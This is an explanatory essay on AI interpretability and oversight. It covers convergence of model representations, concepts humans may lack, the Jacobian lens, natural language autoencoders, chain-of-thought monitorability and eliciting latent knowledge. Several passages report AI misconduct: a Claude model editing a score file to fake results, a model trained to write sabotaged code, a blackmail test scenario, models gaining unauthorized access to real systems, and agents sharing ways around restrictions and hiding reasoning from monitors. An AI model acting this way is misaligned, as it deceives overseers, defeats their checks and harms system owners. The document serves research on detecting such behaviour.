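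### Comparing two models

Researchers can compare two models by giving them the same inputs and checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both. They can't compare activations directly between models, because the numbers mean different things in each.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues did this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten that the language model placed nearest. If *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*) are the two lists for item *i*, its score is the share of neighbours that appear on both:

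|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / 10.

This score, averaged over all the items, was higher for more capable language models. Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of perfect forms.

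The agreement was modest. One typical pair of models scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes in the whole arrangement instead of only the near neighbours. Each model yields a table showing how similar it makes every pair of inputs, and CKA is roughly the correlation between the two tables. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models get higher CKA scores even when they have nothing in common. Suppose that two models produced pure random noise, with *d* numbers for each of *n* inputs. A short calculation gives an expected score of about

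d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, lists of 256 random numbers would score about 0.2, and lists of 1,024 would score about 0.5. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 chances of a high score by luck, and deeper models add more.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. This gave a threshold *τ* that scores from meaningless pairings would rarely exceed. A raw score *s* above the threshold becomes (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and anything lower becomes zero. If *τ* is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

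Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are close together but not on how far apart things are. Similarly, two maps of a city, one drawn by distance and the other by travel time, could show the same café as nearest the station but differ on most of the lengths.

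The correction may also have removed something real. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can subtract more from larger models when researchers keep only the best match between layers. In one family of models, it turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and they could predict this drop from each model alone. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

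### How fine the agreement is

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car at the same angle, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with one about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. But agreement held steady when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, which means the models agreed about broad categories and little else.

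Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the test getting harder, since ten neighbours cover a much shorter distance in a bigger collection. That seems right, but pairs of models of the same kind (two language models or two vision models) did far better in the larger collections, still scoring between 0.35 and 0.62.

To check whether the captions left out too much, Koepke and colleagues tried descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer moved closer to vision models as they got better at reasoning.

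Coarse agreement is enough to tell a dog from a chair. It might not be enough in the hospital example, where the AI had to distinguish a patient who was comfortable from one who merely reported no pain. But vision models and language models are hard to match because they learn from such different material. An assistant trained on a great deal of writing about pain is more likely to share our finer distinctions about it.

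All these models also learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so they may agree because of that shared human source rather than because of how the world is structured. Even if they agreed perfectly, people might not share their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues note that two systems could converge on a distinction that no human has. Bees and many birds, for instance, can see ultraviolet markings that are invisible to us.

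### Comparing models with people

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models questions that people can also answer, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, and its answers showed how it arranged the objects by similarity. The researchers measured how well each model's arrangement could be made to fit a human one, which was based on 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people who had picked the odd one out of three objects.

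Larger models tended to be more human-like (a correlation of 0.45), but size added little once other model features were taken into account. The best predictor was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Models trained this way, and models with wider networks, were also more human-like on 213 emotion words, which are closer to human values than concepts such as lions and banjos.

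Studdiford and colleagues could compare stages of post-training in only three families of models. Training on example answers and on preferences between answers made the models more human-like. Trial and error on tasks with checkable answers had less effect. This doesn't support the fear that trial and error will move an AI's concepts away from ours, but the sample is small and future systems may be trained more intensively.

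More capable models did not always match the human arrangement of concepts more closely. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9 on a difficult reasoning test but matched the human arrangement less well than some much weaker models. FastText, a far smaller system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did notably well. GPT-5.4's concepts may have moved away from ours, or it may just have had its own way of answering unusual questions, such as one about a lion and a banjo.

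The gap is clearer with sarcasm and young people's slang. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 between models and people, compared with 0.95 or above between different groups of people. The correlation between human groups is a useful baseline for judging how far models differ from people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds no correlation across six vision models between how well a model performs and how easily people can interpret it, although a sample this small would reveal only a very strong relationship.

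Researchers also compare models with people by scanning people's brains while they read or look at pictures, then checking how well a model's activations predict the brain activity. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that better vision models resemble both each other and the human visual cortex more closely. With language models, the improvement stops early. According to *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), models with about 3 billion parameters predict brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion.

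*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, 2025) finds that the brain's language network corresponds better to a model's grasp of the rules of language than to its ability to use language for reasoning and other tasks. Larger models may be improving at things the brain does outside that network, so the plateau need not mean that they are becoming less human-like.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text. These models did substantially worse on a set of more than 200 language tasks than similar models that still matched the brain. Moving away from human representations therefore seems to make models worse, at least at tasks that people are good at. It might do no harm, or even help, in areas where human concepts work badly.

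### Looking for concepts that humans lack

Tests built from lions, slang and brain scans can show a familiar concept drifting, but they can't reveal an unfamiliar one. Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to search for those directly. They write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for the ones that people can adequately interpret. What remains is

X = M \ H,

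and they call its members xeno-representations.

Nobody knows whether *X* contains anything. Interpretability researchers have found many familiar concepts inside models, but Pierucci and colleagues suspect that this is because researchers looked for them. Probes depend on human labels, and even when a method doesn't, researchers usually judge its results by whether they can name what it found. Familiar concepts may therefore seem more common in models than they are.

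The criticism is fair, and it weakens any claim that models contain *only* human concepts, but it doesn't establish what else they contain. A familiar label can also mislead. Pierucci and colleagues point out that Menon and others found patterns that matched understandable features of the input but had little effect on what the model computed.

Pierucci and colleagues propose finding patterns in the model first and interpreting them later. A candidate pattern would have to recur across many different inputs. Strengthening or suppressing it would have to have a specific, repeatable effect on the model's behaviour that a random change of the same size did not have. Researchers would choose candidates using one set of data and test them on another, because a search through thousands of patterns will turn up some flukes. Finally, the pattern would have to stay stable while attempts to say what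 it meant failed or kept giving different answers.

A pattern may meet that final condition, resisting every label, either because no human concept fits it or because nobody has thought of the right label yet. Gao's team, for example, at first misread the "stop" neuron in GPT-2. These tests could produce a list of candidates, but they couldn't show that any of them was beyond human understanding.

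So far there are no known candidates for an AI concept that humans lack. Pierucci and colleagues say the examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that fails to resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. People might describe all of these as overturned expectations, but the model could be tracking something more exact. Another example is the point halfway between "love" and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. Such a point exists whenever a model represents both as points in the same space, but it matters only if the model uses it.

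### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a model could make more distinctions than people could ever describe. If activations can take any value, a model has infinitely many possible states. People can write only finite descriptions, and all of these could in principle go in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every way of dividing an infinite set in two. Most divisions of the model's states therefore have no finite description.

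The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a thermostat. There are infinitely many temperatures and, by the same proof, most sets of them have no finite description. Yet the thermostat uses only the division between temperatures above and below 20 degrees.

Real computers also store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the gap then becomes a matter of how long a description must be. The divisions that a network actually makes have a far shorter description, because its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, determine everything it computes.

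Suppose a model has 10 billion weights of 16 bits each, and one of its layers has 4,096 activations, also of 16 bits. Listing an arbitrary division of that layer's states takes one bit per state, while the weights take far fewer:

- listing the states: 2^65,536 bits, a number with nearly 20,000 digits
- storing the weights: 160 billion bits, or 20 gigabytes

The 20 gigabytes, together with a short program to run the network and a note of which pattern to look at, describe any distinction the network draws. But nobody could learn a concept by reading them. People need a short description in terms they already know, or at least a course of lessons they could finish. Whether either exists depends on the concept and can't be settled by counting.

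### Teaching a machine's concepts to people

AlphaZero, a chess program made by DeepMind, is a better test of shared concepts than a language model because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its activations, such as whether a player is in check or can capture the opponent's queen. Most of them became much easier to detect after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

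As AlphaZero grew stronger, however, some concepts became harder to detect. These included the threats on the board and the value of each side's pieces, as a conventional chess program scores them. That fits Olah's suggestion that systems pass through a stage of human-like concepts. But the probes were very simple, so AlphaZero might have kept these concepts in a form that the probes couldn't detect.

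Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible lines of play. For a given position, they searched for a direction *v* in the activations that favoured the line AlphaZero preferred over the lines it rejected. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same step of a preferred and a rejected line, *v* had to satisfy

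v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Of the directions that did, they chose the simplest, meaning one with few large entries.

This produced many candidate concepts, some of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero did not already use it but could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

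In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

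Altogether the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is small. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out.

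In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible exchange. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster described a plan as useful but "not natural".

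Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common, but the player who studied it improved from zero correct answers out of four to two. People can evidently learn something from examples before anyone has put it into words, as children learn to recognize sarcasm before they can define it. A concept with no translation might therefore still be teachable.

The experiment doesn't measure what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the filter had already removed those that another network couldn't learn quickly. Chess games also have clear results, so someone learning a strange idea can test whether it works. An AI's idea of a good society would be harder to test, and if only a few exceptional people could learn it, everyone else would have to trust them.

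Language models could do some of the teaching themselves. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose conversations in which a model works out what someone already understands and adapts its explanations to fit. They imagine a chess model that detects that a player is comfortable with sacrifices but weak at long-term planning, and designs puzzles to suit. They also describe a technique that adds a new word to a model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts, such as what it treats as a good answer. People could then use the word when talking to the model and gradually develop a sense of what it means.

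Most of this is still a proposal. Kim and colleagues warn that such conversations could miss important behaviour and would be hard to evaluate, because each person's questions change what the model teaches. Above all, the method requires the model to cooperate. For a model that might be deceptive, they recommend inspecting its internals instead, perhaps while asking it to explain what the researchers are changing.

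### Results people can check

An AI can also reach results that people could not and still express them in human terms. Pierucci and colleagues give two examples from 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked and analysed its argument. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. About ten thousand agents exchanged millions of messages while working on it, and the solution came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

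A Lean version shows that a proof is correct even if nobody follows it. Mathematicians can try to learn the ideas from an argument they can read. The models could not have written either proof if they had needed concepts with no human counterpart to state their reasoning, but they might still have used such concepts to find the proofs. Similarly, a chess player who says "I moved there to protect my bishop" may be giving a good reason without describing how she noticed the move.

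Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because each step of a proof has to follow from shared definitions. An AI that recommended a medical treatment or an economic policy could give a clear argument and leave out whatever it found hard to explain. Readers would have no equivalent of Lean to check for missing steps.

### Codes between agents

Human language may become less useful to AIs that mostly deal with each other. Pierucci and colleagues cite two older experiments on this. Kottur and colleagues found that agents that had to cooperate could develop their own codes and perform almost perfectly, but people found the codes very hard to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that when agents that could already use human language were rewarded only for succeeding at a task, their language drifted away from ordinary usage, unless extra training constraints preserved its grammar and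 meaning.

Suppose two delivery agents earn rewards only for parcels that arrive on time. "The bridge is closed, so swap routes with me" might shrink to "bridge swap" and eventually to a single symbol, since the agents would gain no reward by keeping the message readable for the depot manager.

A code that people can't read can still express ordinary human thoughts, so the argument about alien concepts depends on whether the agents also start to think differently. Ohmer and colleagues found some evidence of this in simple communication games. Agents came to represent more strongly the features their code distinguished, and partners' internal representations grew more alike. If a code suited to the agents' task distinguished cases that people treat as the same, the agents' concepts might come to distinguish them too.

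Newer work suggests that conventions can also form without this kind of joint training. In a study by Tanaka, groups of language-model agents had to agree on a name for something, and they did so even though the group had no initial preference. One agent's more or less random choice became evidence for the next agent, until a single name prevailed. However, agreeing on a new name for an existing thing is very different from forming a new concept.

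Large groups of agents have so far left records that people can at least partly read. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, and investigators could tell that the agents were asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around restrictions. Such records might become unreadable if developers trained agents together for long periods and rewarded only the results. Lee, Cho and Kiela's experiment suggests that developers could also reward agents for keeping their messages readable, though they might have to accept longer messages and slower work.

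### What would settle the dispute

Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree most about systems that outperform people, so comparisons at a single level of ability can't decide between their views. Researchers would need to repeat the measurements over several generations of models, including on tasks where the models already outperform people. Mathematics would be a good place to start, since researchers can check a model's answers even when they don't understand how it found them.

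Researchers would also need a fairer sample of the patterns inside a model. They could choose the patterns with the largest effects on the model's behaviour, rather than those they could name. They could then show volunteers many examples of each pattern, ask them to predict what the model would do in new cases, and measure the share of patterns that people could not learn to predict after a given amount of teaching. Wentworth's view would look much stronger if that share stayed small as models became more capable than people, and Yudkowsky's would if it kept growing despite better teaching. Another rough measure is how much is lost when natural language autoencoders translate activations into words and back, though some of what is lost may be noise or the result of poor translation.

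Developers could test whether shared concepts come from the world or from human writing by training capable systems on data with as little human influence as possible, such as raw measurements of weather, chemicals or animal movements. AlphaZero is only a partial test, because people invented chess and its rules force every player to care about check. It would support natural abstractions if systems trained on raw measurements formed concepts such as storms, acids and herds on their own. They might also form other useful concepts, which researchers could then try to teach people.

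None of this would show directly whether an AI shares the concepts that human values depend on. To find out, researchers would have to look for cases where people and models disagree about what counts as comfort, consent or harm. They should include unusual cases like the heavily sedated patient, because almost any concept of comfort will give the right answer for a patient who is awake and talking. They should also compare these disagreements with those among people, who also differ in what they mean by "harm". If a model differed from the average person no more than one person differs from another, it would be hard to call it alien, at least in the cases tested.

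## How much of a model humans can check

Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI has any regard for people, because an AI without it would also have reason to behave well while people could switch it off. Auditors can learn more by reading the reasoning a model writes out or by trying to interpret its activations. Tools for reading activations improved a lot in 2026, while written reasoning was becoming less reliable as evidence.

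### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool developed at Anthropic. It lists the words a model is ready to use, whether or not the model writes them.

A language model keeps a list of activations for each piece of text it reads, and every layer updates that list. After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers, *W*, turns the list into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model is likely to write next. Lists from earlier layers are in a different format, so the lens converts them to the one *W* works with.

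To build it, the researchers take the list *h* at some layer ℓ and some position *t* in the text. They calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the final list at that position and at each later one. The answer is a grid of slopes, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. They then average these grids over many positions in 1,000 different prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t.

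To read a new activation, they multiply it by this average grid and apply the model's own table:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h)).

Here "norm" rescales the list, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

Averaging a pattern's effects across many prompts separates what it generally does from what it happens to do in one text. Suppose strengthening a pattern makes "spider" more likely in nearly every prompt, but makes "barn" more likely only in a story about a spider in a barn. The average will still show the effect on "spider", but the effect on "barn" will almost disappear.

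Every word in the vocabulary now has its own pattern at each layer. The vocabulary has more words than the list has numbers, so mixing enough of these patterns could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only what a few word patterns can produce when added together in positive amounts. They call this the J-space, and they acknowledge that how many patterns to allow is somewhat arbitrary.

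### What a model does with its J-space

The researchers changed the words to test whether they were only a by-product of thinking that happens elsewhere in the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its pattern becomes active partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

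They also suppressed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in perfect Spanish. The network evidently used information about the language in two ways, only one of which went through the J-space.

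Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with global workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. According to the theory, specialized systems do most of the brain's work unconsciously and in parallel. We become aware of something when it enters a small shared workspace that the other systems can draw on. The J-space seems to have a similar function, but the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, whereas a model broadcasts information in a single pass through its layers. The researchers take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

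According to Anthropic, the J-space accounts for under 10% of the activity inside Claude and holds at most a few dozen concepts at any moment. So the lens covers a small but apparently important part of the network.

### What a list of words can tell an auditor

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the pattern for "manipulation" was active. In another test, researchers had trained a model in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests where its code looked unremarkable, its J-space contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud".

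In a third case, a well-known test, Claude works as an email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never responded with blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. An auditor who saw only the original behaviour would have judged the model too favourably.

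The lens also has technical limits. It finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they shift to the word the model is about to write. The averaging also introduces errors, because some positions in the text contribute very noisy slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate grid for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as an early result.

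A list of words is also ambiguous. "Blackmail" might be active because a model is planning blackmail, or because it has recognized a situation that could lead to it. The two AI landlords in the heating example would probably both have "tenants", "cold" and "complain" in their J-spaces, since both have to predict how the tenants will react. Only the second treats the tenants' discomfort as bad in itself. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to suppress the patterns for the tenants' discomfort, keep the expected profits the same, and see whether the choice of heating changed. The lens could help find the patterns to suppress, but the evidence of regard for the tenants would come from the experiment.

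### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that produces whole sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

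h → description → ĥ.

Training rewards both copies for making *ĥ* close to *h*. This is like a game in which one player describes a picture over the telephone and the other draws it. If the drawing matches the picture, the description must have contained a lot of information about it.

Nobody has to label activations in advance, which answers part of Pierucci and colleagues' complaint that researchers find only the concepts they look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on three Claude models and found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, the descriptions could reveal a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. During the audit of Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents that could use the method also did better than agents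 without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to the data that had made it misaligned.

However, the reward depends on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly encourage faithful or even readable descriptions. The two telephone players might come to use "a stormy evening" for any picture with a lot of grey in it. Their drawings would be good, but an eavesdropper would get the wrong idea. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it can add plausible details that aren't in the activation. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied. An auditor would be wise to treat each description as a lead to follow up.

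Both tools can return only human words. If a model had a xeno-representation, a concept with no adequate human counterpart, the lens would list the nearest words and the verbalizer would describe it in phrases people already use. A long description might convey some of the concept, but neither tool would reliably indicate that the words were a poor fit.

### Reasoning in writing

A model's chain of thought is in words, so an automated monitor can easily read it. OpenAI has relied on this monitoring more than on any other way of checking how its models behave in new situations. Its researchers reward a model for good results but try not to reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from such pressure.

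Pachocki now reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less, for three reasons. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they can do much more without writing anything down.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied these trends at OpenAI by looking at how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought looks like. Models did better without written reasoning when their initial training had given them a lower perplexity, meaning they were less uncertain about the next piece of text. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Training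 by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call the two indicators imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The link with perplexity is awkward for developers, because the first stage of training is meant to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the link holds consistently and asks every leading company to publish the figures for its own models. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their chains of thought as reassuring, but the later findings make that harder to count on.

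The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its final output. Nobody has to label the reasoning as good or bad, and there is no monitor that the model could learn to please. The training improved all three test models, whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. It is not yet known whether it works as well on the largest systems. Even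 reasoning that predicts a model's answer could leave out why the model prefers that answer.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Even a full and readable chain of thought may not reveal what a model believes. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes decoding a model's expected answer from its activations while it reasons, then comparing that answer with the text it has written so far. A model may in effect have settled on an answer while its text still presents the question as open.

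In the summer of 2026, the difference became a practical problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. AISI reported a fourth incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic blamed its own security practices, the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and what it calls motivated reasoning.

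That last diagnosis should make investigators careful about taking a model's words at face value. Suppose a model writes, "This server is probably part of the exercise," and then breaks into it. The model may have made an honest mistake, or it may have reached that conclusion because doing so let it continue the task. In the second case, correcting its beliefs about servers would do little good, because it would reach some other convenient conclusion next time. One test is to rerun the situation with clear evidence that the server is real. If the model stops, the mistake was probably genuine. If it finds a new reason to carry on, the stated belief probably didn't cause the original break-in.

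Pachocki describes how such reasoning could arise. A model may start with broadly decent patterns of thought, but enough training on very hard tasks can teach it to bend them until they permit whatever achieves the goal. Its reasoning would still include the words "safe" and "authorized", but they would no longer constrain what it does.

### The field changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain completely how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey, who leads much of this research, announced on December 3, 2026 that the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful and that the team needs to investigate incidents like those of the summer, which often requires knowing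 what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems where it can measure progress on existing models. Its leading example is an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the tests. When Anthropic's researchers adjusted the model's activations to make it less aware of being tested, the figure rose to about 8%. They improved the audit without understanding most of what the model was doing. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) adds that a simple adjustment worked better here than more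 complex methods.

This helps answer particular questions, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, but it is less helpful for ruling out every hidden way a model might disregard human perspectives. That would take something closer to the complete account that both teams have stopped making their main goal.

For now, auditors do fairly well when they know there is something to find. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research digest, summarizes an exercise in which teams investigated a model with a hidden goal that researchers had planted. Teams that could inspect the model and its training data found the goal, but a team that could only send it ordinary questions did not. Taylor, a researcher at AISI, judges present oversight to be "Not great, not terrible", because auditors can usually find hidden goals that a model is aware of and catch models that misbehave deliberately.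 But he warns that oversight may be easier now than it will be later. He expects the main difficulty to come from models that understand their situation better and do work that people find harder to follow. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation may change.

### Asking the AI what it knows

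If people can't read a model's activations, they might train it to tell them what it knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) why this is harder than it sounds.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI is very good at predicting what the vault's camera will show, so it must have a detailed internal picture of what happens inside. Its owners add a second component, the reporter, which uses this internal picture to answer questions in English. They train the reporter on cases where they already know the truth. For example, they reward it for saying that the diamond is there when they can confirm that it is.

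Two very different reporters would do equally well. One is a translator, which finds the part of the AI's internal picture that represents the diamond and reports what is there. The other is a simulator of people, which works out what the owners would believe after watching the video and reports that. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy that looks identical on camera, and the AI's internal picture includes the swap. The translator would report that the diamond is gone, and the simulator would report that it is safe.

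Training rewards the translator and the simulator equally on cases that the owners can judge correctly, because the truth and the owners' belief are the same. It favours the simulator on cases that they judge wrongly. In the hospital example, the translator loses reward for telling the truth if the glass copy fools the owners.

The owners could catch the glass copy by adding sensors, hiring a jeweller or using other AIs to examine the evidence. But the same training would also favour a reporter that simulated these better-informed owners, and that reporter would fail on the first case that fooled them.

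ARC also considered favouring whichever reporter is simpler. If the AI represents the diamond much as people do, the translator only needs to find that representation and put it into words, which could take a very short program. If the AI represents the vault in terms with no easy counterpart in ours, the translator might need a long set of rules. The simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, which doesn't get longer as the AI's concepts get stranger. If those concepts are strange enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator, and a preference for simplicity favours the wrong reporter. A preference for fast reporters has a similar weakness. Simulating a person's thoughts takes a lot of computation, but translating from very foreign terms might too.

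ARC looked for a method that would work even in the worst case and did not find one. Real models may be easier to work with than that. If their concepts stay close to ours, as Wentworth expects, honest translation could be the easiest thing for them to learn. The tools Anthropic developed also avoid part of the problem. No person grades a natural language autoencoder's descriptions, so its training does little to favour what people would believe over what the activation contains. The descriptions may still mislead for a different reason, which is that the autoencoder's two halves can pass information between them in ways that outsiders don't understand.

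### What a clean audit is worth

Failing to audit an AI doesn't change its values, only how much confidence people are entitled to have in them.

Suppose that people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an AI has regard for them. They run an audit that would catch disregard with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of regard becomes

P(regard | clean audit) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)),

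where *p* is the starting probability.

Let *s* depend on two things: whether disregard would show up in the part of the model that auditors can read, and whether they would notice it there. If the chance that it shows up is 10% and they would notice it 90% of the time, *s* is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. A clean result then raises confidence from 50% to only about 52%. If the chance that it shows up is 90%, *s* is 81% and confidence rises to about 84%. The starting point matters as well, as the last column shows for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might be:

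| Chance of catching disregard | Confidence after a clean audit, starting at 50% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5% |
| 9% | 52% | 5.5% |
| 81% | 84% | 22% |
| 99% | 99% | 84% |

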